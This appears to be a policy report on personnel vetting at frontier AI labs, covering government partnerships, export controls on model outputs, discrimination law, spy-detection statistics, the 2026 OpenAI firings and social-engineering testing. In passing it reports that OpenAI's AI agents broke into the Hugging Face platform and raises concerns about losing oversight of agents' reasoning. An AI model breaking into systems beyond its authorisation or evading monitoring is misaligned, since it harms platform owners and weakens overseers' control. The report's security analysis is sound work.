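The government holds evidence that private vetting lacks, so some proposals would have it help labs vet their staff without clearing them. The most concrete step so far is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and security research.

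Companies need not accept the offer, and agencies can meet the instruction without vetting anyone. The memorandum also creates no new legal powers, since agencies must act within existing law and available funds.

The SL5 Task Force has moved in the same direction. Thiergart and colleagues updated their standard on 4 June, the day before the memorandum. The Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working version of the revised text, describes two ways to vet people with unescorted access to the weights. A lab could enter a formal partnership in which the government uses its own powers to investigate and adjudicate. The Task Force considers this the strongest option, but it may need new legislation. Alternatively, the lab could run the SenL scheme alone, ideally with information from the government. Rescreening intervals are unchanged for labs that use SenL, while government rules would apply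 under a partnership. The working text omits the Private SF-86. The Task Force calls vetting at the highest grades an active area of research, and MATS, a research training programme, lists the standard's next version among the team's projects on its mentor page, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July, also treats vetting as a joint job for government and industry. Gekker and colleagues argue that labs face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The leaders they consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance, and public-private partnerships sixth. The paper discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, a security company that could profit from such partnerships. That conflict of interest has less bearing on the case for government help with vetting, which rests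 on records that no company can sell. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme with personnel security as one of its five parts.

The simplest way for the government to help would be to brief labs on how foreign services recruit AI staff and which front companies and talent programmes they use. Labs could then write better vetting questions without handing over anyone's name. A name check would be more useful. The engineer would give written consent, an agency would search its files, and the lab would receive a recommendation. A full federal investigation would give the most assurance, but a Top Secret clearance usually takes eight months, and the Task Force wants labs to be able to switch on their highest level of security within six. Custodians would therefore have to start the process well in advance.

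A name check for custodians alone looks like the best trade-off. It would cover about 60 people in the hypothetical lab and search the records that could expose a planted candidate. The government and the lab would first have to agree on how someone could challenge a bad result, and whether the agencies could keep the names or use them for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement. Without clear limits, honest foreign-born staff would have good reason to refuse consent.

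The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026, and by early December no agency had publicly announced a vetting service for labs. The NSA's known activity concerns the models themselves. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the agency's talks with developers were about carrying out a voluntary model-testing programme. In October the NSA (2026) joined other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents. Private arrangements may exist, and the memorandum called for a classified annex, but a lab hiring custodians now should not count on the government to vet them.

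## Vetting staff who are not US citizens

Much of the American AI workforce comes from abroad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used publication records to identify 217 leading AI researchers in the United States. Career data as of September 2022 showed that 70 per cent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 people from China. Most of the 217 were senior academics, so the group is only a rough guide to who works at AI labs.

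In a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, 31 per cent of those working at US institutions had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 per cent in China (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). The Chinese share had reached 38 per cent by 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Labs do not publish such figures for their own staff.

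When a lab vets staff who are not US citizens, export law requires it to treat some employees differently because of their citizenship, but discrimination law forbids most such treatment.

### A deemed export, step by step

The engineer in the last two sections is a US citizen, but suppose her colleague is a chemist from China on a work visa. The lab asks the chemist to find out whether an unreleased model would help someone make a chemical weapon. The model still lacks some of the safeguards planned for the public version, and it gives her a detailed production method. Under export law, the lab may have exported weapons technology to China, even though the chemist never left California.

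This is a deemed export, the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. To find out whether it needed a licence, the lab has to answer four questions:

1. **Is she a "foreign person"?** BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exempt people with green cards, refugees and people granted asylum. A work visa gives no exemption.
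2. **Did she receive controlled technology?** Commerce's rules cover information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item, such as certain chemical reactors. The State Department's arms rules, ITAR, cover the weapons themselves. Published information is generally exempt.
3. **Which country counts?** Commerce looks at her most recent citizenship or permanent residence. ITAR counts every citizenship she has ever held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. A chemist who had moved from China to Canada and become a citizen there would be Canadian under one set of rules, and both Chinese and Canadian under the other.
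4. **Would sending the information to that country need a licence?** If so, the lab needed one before she saw the answer.

The second question is hard because nobody knows what the model will produce until she asks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR specialist, questioned public models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapon. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, although the testers did not try to bypass any safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the information was correct. The article argues that the company is the exporter because it controls access, and that it can owe civil penalties even if it meant no harm.

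The lab could have a colleague with a green card run the test and give the chemist only the scores. That would waste some of her expertise, since the lab needs a chemist to judge whether the method would work.

### The June 2026 letter

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers.

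The order had little to do with staff. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* reports that researchers at Amazon had found that Fable 5 could be prompted to reveal software flaws, which officials considered serious. Nearly a week later, many employees still did not know why the government had acted, and managers had changed their explanation several times.

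A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* on Mondaq. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said deemed exports no longer needed a licence either, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Foreign staff had gone without Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days.

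The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules apply to a "release" of technology, which has usually meant handing over something like source code. Someone who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's code or weights. Mayer Brown adds that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One customer sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later and the legal question remains open. Just Security warns that the government could impose similar controls on any lab's next model, and cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether.

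The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers direct access to weights a much clearer case of release. But the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list. A foreign custodian who can copy an entire model may now need no licence, even though the chemist who reads one answer about a nerve agent needs one. Export compliance therefore cannot replace vetting staff according to what they can access.

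### A technology control plan

Companies in defence, aerospace and chipmaking have employed foreign engineers under these rules for decades. They use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see controlled information and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security's proposal for adapting these plans to AI labs relies on five practices.

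**Access tiers** come first because they determine how many people the other steps affect. In the invented lab of 3,000, suppose 200 of the 500 researchers are on visas. If every researcher can read every evaluation transcript, the lab has 200 possible deemed exports. Restricting weapons and hacking evaluations to a team of 20, eight of them on visas, reduces that number to eight.

Logs have to record prompts and the model's responses. In other industries it is enough to record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. The logs will contain any such information the model produces, so the people who review them also need to be in the right tier.

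**List screening** compares names and employers with government lists of restricted parties. According to BIS, a company can hire a former employee of an Indian organisation on the Entity List, and the ordinary licence rules apply. But if the person is only on sabbatical from that organisation, the company needs a licence to share with them any technology subject to the export rules, even technology that normally needs no licence for India.

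**Review of "substantive contacts"** covers the travel, business and personal ties described in the last section. The ITAR provision that uses this test applies to foreign companies receiving American defence technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls*, so a US lab would be adopting it voluntarily. Under the rule's text, reproduced by FindLaw, nationality alone does not bar access, but an employee with substantive contacts in certain countries, including China, is presumed to be a risk. Copied literally, the rule would count against almost anyone with parents in China. A lab would do better to treat a contact as a reason to ask questions.

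**Licences** cover the remaining cases. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one person per application. The lab submits the chemist's passport and visa, its control plan, a precise description of her work, and a résumé listing her education, jobs, publications and any military service, with every gap explained. Officials use the résumé to judge whether the technology might be diverted, so the process amounts to a modest government background check. Their policy is to approve if the risk is acceptable and the lab accepts conditions, including a yearly report on her visa and job. She must stay away from the controlled work while she waits.

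The lab could not get her a licence for the weapon itself, because ITAR has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. It would have to keep her off evaluations designed to draw out that kind of answer, though she could still use the model for other work.

### What discrimination law allows

Labs usually cannot legally reserve sensitive jobs for US citizens, though that would be the simplest policy. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from discriminating by citizenship in hiring and firing against US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most people who recently got green cards. The chemist has only a work visa, so this rule does not cover her, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects her from discrimination by national origin. A lab might survive a claim under these two laws if it turned away every visa holder, but probably not if it turned away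 only Chinese ones. Other federal and state laws add to the risk in both cases.

Both laws have exceptions. An employer may insist on citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Under Title VII, it may refuse someone who has not met a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. Neither exception covers a lab that decides by itself that a job is sensitive. If export law bars the chemist from one evaluation, the lab can keep her off it, but that does not justify refusing to employ her.

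The Justice Department has enforced these limits against companies that misread export rules. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 after advertising jobs only for citizens, or only for citizens and green-card holders, because it mistakenly believed the rules required this. General Motors, which had combined its export check with its check on the right to work, paid $365,000 in 2023 in a case about demanding unnecessary documents from non-citizens. Also in 2023, the department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and asylum holders from applying and refusing to hire them. SpaceX had said that export law restricted whom it could hire. The department dropped that case in February 2025 and has since focused more on employers that prefer visa holders to Americans.

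These penalties are trivial for a frontier lab, but the mistakes are easy to avoid. After making a job offer, a lab can ask every new employee the same export-control question, keep the answers separate from the right-to-work form, and not share them with hiring managers. This would also give it a reliable list of employees who are foreign persons, which it would need to respond quickly to another letter.

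### Whether to employ Chinese nationals at all

Mint reports that some Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. The best argument for this view is that even loyal staff could be coerced. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and many researchers have parents whom officials could visit. One security analyst, whom Saxena quotes from the Financial Times, argued that ties to certain countries can leave people open to exploitation even if they do not want to harm their employer. The US government reserves clearances for citizens and treats relatives abroad as a possible concern under its foreign-influence guideline. If a single custodian can give away a model, a lab might reasonably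 accept losing some good candidates to reduce that risk.

The opposing argument is that the people a lab turns away keep doing AI research. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) describes the contest for talent as largely zero-sum, with China having one researcher fewer for each one the United States attracts. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were then at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. If exclusion drove away a quarter of the 87, the number who had gone to China could triple, and they would legally take what they had learned with them.

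A nationality rule would also miss several known threats. North Korean applicants pose as Americans, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have already tried to get jobs there. Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is Saudi. He had an appointment for a naturalisation interview, which normally requires a green card, so the deemed-export rules would probably not have applied to him.

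The retention figures are limited as evidence about spying, because someone can stay in America for a whole career and still steal. A researcher like Ding, the convicted Google engineer, would have counted as a retention success until his arrest. The sample is also small, and 40 of the 87 are now professors, who don't guard model weights.

### The China Initiative

The closest thing to a test of the officials' view is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to catch economic spies and caught some. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation with an invitation to give a talk in Nanjing. GE worked with the FBI to draw Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. A US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

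Many other cases involved university researchers accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not agree. MIT Technology Review analysed 77 cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Many cases were still pending, so the final conviction rate was higher, and some prosecutions may have failed because of the difficulty of proof seen in Ding's case.

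When the department ended the programme, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no bias in its decisions, but that grouping the cases together had fed a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. This matters for a lab's own security, because the lab needs an engineer who gets a strange invitation to Nanjing to report it, and people who expect to become suspects will be slower to do so.

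The initiative's record supports asking about undisclosed jobs, payments and invitations, which featured in both the good cases and the bad ones, but gives much less support to treating nationality as evidence. A lab could reasonably keep the nationality rule for the few evaluations where the law requires it, and use the substantive-contacts review for everyone who can access the weights.

### Residence and British vetting

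Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. British national security vetting puts less weight on citizenship than the American system and more on how long someone has lived in the country. The usual guide is:

| Level | Typical access | UK residence normally expected |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Sensitive sites, or close work with public figures at risk | 3 years |
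| Security Check | Regular access to Secret material | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material | 10 years |

The UK residence requirement exists because investigators cannot check much about someone whose records are all in another country. A shorter period of residence does not automatically disqualify an applicant, and departments can make allowances, for example for people who were abroad on government service. Some posts, especially in the intelligence agencies, do require British citizenship.

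The residence guide can surprise Americans. A French researcher who has lived in London for 12 years meets the guide for Developed Vetting, while a British researcher who has just returned from a doctorate and a job in California may not. The guide is also an obstacle for the people labs most want to hire. A 27-year-old who came to Britain at 22 for a doctorate would not reach ten years of residence until 32.

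Most London lab staff could not get this vetting because, much as in the United States, a government department or an approved contractor has to sponsor them. A lab can still use the same idea by working out how much of a person's last ten years it can verify and hiring a firm to check records abroad for the rest. A London lab has less freedom than a Californian one to select staff by nationality, because Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. The act allows proportionate measures to safeguard national security, but a company relying on that exception without government backing would be taking a risk.

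US export law also applies to US technology in London. BIS treats the release of controlled technology there to an Indian employee, for example, as a "deemed reexport" to India, unless an exception applies or the employee has become a British citizen or permanent resident. The June letter went further and made no exception even for British staff in the UK.

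## How much vetting catches and what it costs

Most of what researchers know about vetting comes from studying people it failed to screen out. In 1985 US authorities arrested John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been spying for 20 years. The next year the Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, to study how to keep untrustworthy people out of sensitive jobs. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed the 209 people in the centre's database. Most spied for foreign governments, but some leaked secrets to the press or broke export laws.

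### How many spies held a clearance

The table shows what clearance each person held when the spying began.

| Clearance | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret or above | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Secret or Confidential | 13 | 19 | 11 |
| None | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Of the 209 spies in the database, 138 (66 per cent) held a clearance. This share doesn't measure how often vetting fails, because the database leaves out people whom vetting turned away, unless they spied anyway. Spies need access to secrets, and most people with access have passed a check, so cleared staff would make up most of the list even if vetting had turned away nine in ten would-be spies.

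The share with no clearance rose from 18 per cent in the earliest group to 43 per cent in the latest, partly because authorities now treat a wider range of offences as espionage. Of these 62 people, 22 had an accomplice, usually someone with current access, and 12 had lost their access and relied on what they remembered or had kept. A lab that vets only its current staff will miss both groups.

Five others stole classified material. One was Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a Washington transcription firm, who had once held a clearance as an FBI clerk and had since been through drug rehabilitation. In 1985 the firm had him tearing up classified papers, and he took a stack home and offered it to the Soviet Union. The firm had let him work without the required clearance, so no check had failed.

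### Planted before hiring, or turned afterwards

It is harder to tell how many of the 209 already meant to spy when they were hired. Herbig classes 120 as volunteers and 87 as recruits, but people can volunteer or be recruited before or after they get a job.

The clearest cases of planted staff involve Cuba. Its intelligence service recruited Marta Velazquez when she was a graduate student in Washington, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. In 1985 both went to Cuba for training, which included practice polygraph tests. Montes then became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. Kendall Myers agreed to work for Cuba and then, on its instructions, looked for a job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department, which gave him a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance. He and his wife spied for about 30 years.

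Authorities have stopped some planted candidates. Glenn Shriver took money from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA, but the FBI arrested him in 2010 before he got the job. Still, a candidate well prepared by a state can pass the government's most thorough check.

For many of the others, something went wrong in their lives shortly before they began. Herbig found these problems, some of which overlap:

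| Reported problem | People | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Began an affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Immediate financial crisis that seems to have set off the spying | 16 | 8% |
| Conflict, at work or elsewhere, that seems to have set it off | 16 | 8% |

These figures are probably undercounts, since they come mostly from press reports and court papers. They also lack a comparison group, and many loyal people have debts and failing marriages. The timing is more informative, because half of those who began spying after 1990 were 40 or older, so a check when they were hired might have come 15 years too early.

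### Which parts of an investigation find anything

Spending more on an investigation does not always uncover more damaging information. In *Issues Developed in Background Investigations Conducted by Defense Investigative Service*, Lewis, Carney and Koucheravy (1989) compared 881 ordinary background investigations with 812 special ones and found little difference in the type or amount of damaging information.

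In 2001 PERSEREC found that some sources in Top Secret reinvestigations yielded far more than others, and that investigators could use the results from the productive ones to decide when to consult the rest. It then tested a two-phase reinvestigation, described in its *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS*. Investigators checked references and residence records and interviewed neighbours only if they had found something in another source. This saved substantial resources and missed very little.

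A lab could follow the same order, starting with the disclosure form, credit and court records, former employers and an interview, and calling the references when something needs explaining. But these studies measured how often a source revealed problems such as debts or drinking, not how often it revealed a spy. A source that often reveals debts may be useless against someone like Montes. For the few jobs that a state might target, the lab should still find its own referees.

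Spies seem to be caught mainly through surveillance and tips, not routine checks. Surveillance and tips make up about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in Herbig's study, though officials often conceal how they caught someone. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that colleagues and managers are often the best or only people to detect insiders.

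### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of a group that has whatever a test is looking for. When it is very low, even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag innocent people, because there are so many more of them.

The best-known worked example concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which it thought was better than a real polygraph could manage. An examiner can set the threshold for failure to catch most spies or to spare most loyal staff:

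| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the second, one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

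Real results would probably be worse. The committee based its accuracy estimate on 57 studies that tested people about a specific event, usually a mock crime. Examiners in those studies could tell lies from truth at well above chance. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. The committee also worried that spies could learn to beat the test, as the Cubans evidently hoped when they gave Velazquez and Montes practice.

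A failed test can still give investigators a reason to look further. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who had been selling secrets to Russia since 1994, did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. Investigators then examined his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996.

The same arithmetic applies to any kind of screening. Suppose a lab has 2,000 people with sensitive access, and two of them are foreign agents. Its vetting flags half of all agents and 5 per cent of honest staff:

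- Agents flagged: 2 × 0.5 = 1
- Honest staff flagged: 1,998 × 0.05 = about 100

The lab therefore flags about 100 honest people and one agent, and misses the other agent. Each flagged person has about a 1 per cent chance of being an agent, ten times the average for the lab. Firing all 101 would remove a twentieth of the lab's most trusted staff and leave one agent in place. Investigating each of them for a 40-hour week would take two investigators a year.

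Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more agents. If the process flagged only 0.5 per cent of honest staff, the lab would investigate 11 people instead of 101. If it caught every agent but still flagged 5 per cent of honest staff, the lab would have to pick out the two agents from a list that also included 100 innocent people.

The result also depends on which group the lab screens. Suppose a foreign intelligence service had placed one agent among 60 weight custodians. The same process would flag about three honest custodians and have an even chance of flagging the agent, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct. This is a good reason to vet a small group deeply and everyone else lightly.

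Both rates in this example are invented, and there seem to be no public measurements of either for background checks. The true rates could be much worse. A state-trained candidate may have far less than a 50% chance of being flagged, and RUSI says some lists of warning signs appear to be based on little more than guesswork.

### Benefits other than catching agents

Defenders of vetting can reply that it may also deter people from applying or from spying, and may keep out people who would be easy to blackmail. It also gives the security team a baseline for comparing later behaviour.

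The evidence for deterrence is indirect. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably did discourage some violations and prompt some confessions, but only because people believed it worked. People who do spy can be careless about the risk of being caught. In Herbig's study, 58 people began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of embassies likely to want American secrets. The study would not include anyone whom vetting had deterred from spying.

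Coercion was the sole or main motive for only five of the 209 people in Herbig's study, and all five began spying before 1980. Foreign services may seldom use coercion, or clearance rules may have kept out the people most open to it, and it is unclear from these figures which explanation is right. The figures are also a poor guide to a lab's foreign staff, because Herbig studied only American citizens. A researcher whose parents live under an authoritarian government may face a kind of pressure that few people in the study faced.

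The case for later monitoring is stronger, because so many of the known triggers came after hiring. The rules that come with vetting can also expose people who break them. The FBI began watching Robert Hoffman, a Navy submariner with access to highly classified information, after he travelled to Belarus without following security guidelines. An undercover operation later caught him trying to pass secrets to people he thought were Russian. But reporting rules depend on honest answers. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor, hid an affair with a Chinese graduate student by changing her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

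Monitoring also depends on colleagues, who are reluctant to inform on each other. When PERSEREC asked the American public in 1994 what people should do about a co-worker who was breaking security rules, respondents split evenly between reporting it at once and first telling the person to stop. In practice, cleared staff very rarely reported colleagues. In later focus groups, staff said they would report behaviour with a clear link to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but were less willing to report drinking or marital trouble. A lab will probably get more reports if it asks staff about copied files and unexplained access than if it asks them to watch each other's private lives.

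### Delay and lost hires

Fees are the smallest burden of vetting. PERSEREC put the average price of a Single Scope Background Investigation at $1,271 in fiscal 1993, and even today's price is trivial beside an AI researcher's pay. Delay is a bigger problem. RUSI, citing a critical 2023 report by the National Audit Office, notes that British clearances take months, as American ones do. A good candidate may have several offers, and a rival lab that checks less can hire them while the first lab is still waiting.

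The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could drive away skilled people by casting suspicion on them or making them fear that it would. Any screening with a high false-alarm rate carries the same risk. If the invented lab hired 400 people a year into sensitive jobs and rejected everyone it flagged, it would turn away about 20 honest candidates a year.

Those errors would probably affect some groups more than others. Some evidence suggests that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react to a polygraph the way examiners expect liars to. In a private check, people born abroad will have more to report when asked about foreign ties. The lab can reduce the unfairness by treating a flag as a reason to talk with the person.

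### Files worth stealing

In 2015, the US government disclosed the worst known loss of vetting files. Suspected Chinese hackers had entered the network of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2014, using credentials stolen from a contractor. By the time OPM discovered the intrusion in April 2015, the hackers had copied records on 21.5 million people.

About 19.7 million of these people had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses or partners. The files included SF-86 forms and some investigators' interview notes. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The government paid a company $133 million to protect victims against identity theft, but this protection was of little help against a foreign intelligence service. According to press reports, the CIA withdrew some officers from Beijing, fearing that China could check the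 embassy's staff list against the stolen records and see who was missing from the records.

A lab's collection of vetting files would be far smaller but easier for a thief to use, because every file would concern someone at a company the thief already wanted to enter. The safest course is to keep only the decision and delete the answers behind it once any period for legal challenges has passed. But this would remove much of the baseline that makes later monitoring useful. Keeping full files only on custodians would be a reasonable compromise.

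### Dissent and the OpenAI firings

Security teams look for resentment and unexplained outside contacts, and employees who think their company is behaving dangerously may show both. Disgruntlement was the main motive for 27 of the 209 spies in Herbig's database. In seven cases that began after 1990, the information went to the American public, usually through journalists, so the database includes people whose supporters would call them whistleblowers.

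OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 shows how bitter a dispute over this distinction can become. The case began as a leak investigation rather than routine vetting, but it centered on similar questions about outside contacts and trust.

On 1 September the tech news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff asked Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI called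 all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the firings. The company has a fair point about the chats, because if an employee discusses unreleased work with an outsider in messages that delete themselves, nobody can later check what the employee disclosed.

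The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In an open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also deny being the source of the article. Greenblatt also says he did not leak confidential information to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

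Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that was investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

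Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company caught a real breach, used its security rules against critics, or did some of both.

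Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but whichever account is true, the fear is easy to understand when employees cannot see what the three did wrong.

OpenAI had a similar case in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He had warned board members about weak security. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. After the 2026 firings, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

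California's 2025 AI safety law protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly covers staff whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or to people inside the company who have the power to act. It would probably not protect messages to an outside researcher.

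When a lab dismisses an employee, it could give written reasons and allow an appeal, as the government does for people who lose a clearance. The appeal could go to a reviewer who does not report to the managers the employee has criticised. The lab could also tell staff beforehand what they may share. Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October 2026 and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. If an employee discloses something on such a list, an investigator can at least show them which item it was.

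## Planning and running a social-engineering test

Vetting cannot show whether a custodian of model weights would fall for a convincing caller, so a company that wants to know has to try deceiving its staff. Even if an outside firm carries out the test, the manager who commissions it must decide beforehand whom to deceive, how far the testers may go and what happens to an employee who is fooled.

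Banks have more experience with these tests than AI labs. In 2014 the Bank of England began CBEST, a scheme in which outside specialists attack a bank's live systems as its most likely attackers would. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses a similar framework, TIBER-EU, for the tests that EU law requires of large banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. Both schemes cover people as well as computers. In the United States, the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes general testing methods. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists unannounced social-engineering attempts as a training exercise and attempts to get past a building's entrances as a security test.

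Frontier labs have no scheme of this kind. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier simulated attacks second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Irregular, which employs three of the paper's authors, sells such tests. Until someone writes the specifications, a lab can copy most of what it needs from the banks.

### The question to answer

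A test is worth running only if the result could change what the lab does. For example, a lab could test whether a caller who knows only public facts can persuade the help desk to reset a custodian's login. If the caller succeeds, the lab knows which procedure to fix. Testing only whether staff can be fooled is much less useful, because in any large company somebody can be.

In a TIBER-EU test, the company sets at least one "flag" for each system in scope, an objective that the testers try to reach, such as getting at confidential data. The test has no pass or fail result. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) also provides for "leg-ups", in which the company gives stuck testers some access or information so that they can try the next stage. For example, if no employee gives up a password in the first month, the company can give the testers an ordinary account to find out what a thief could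 have done with one. The company has to log this help so that readers of the final report don't think the testers succeeded without it.

### Written authority and the Iowa arrests

Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, and set off the alarm. The state's court administration had hired their firm to test its security. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the two men showed them a letter of authorisation. The deputies phoned officials named in the letter and at first seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff came and had the men arrested, because the courthouse belonged to the county and nobody had told him about a test.

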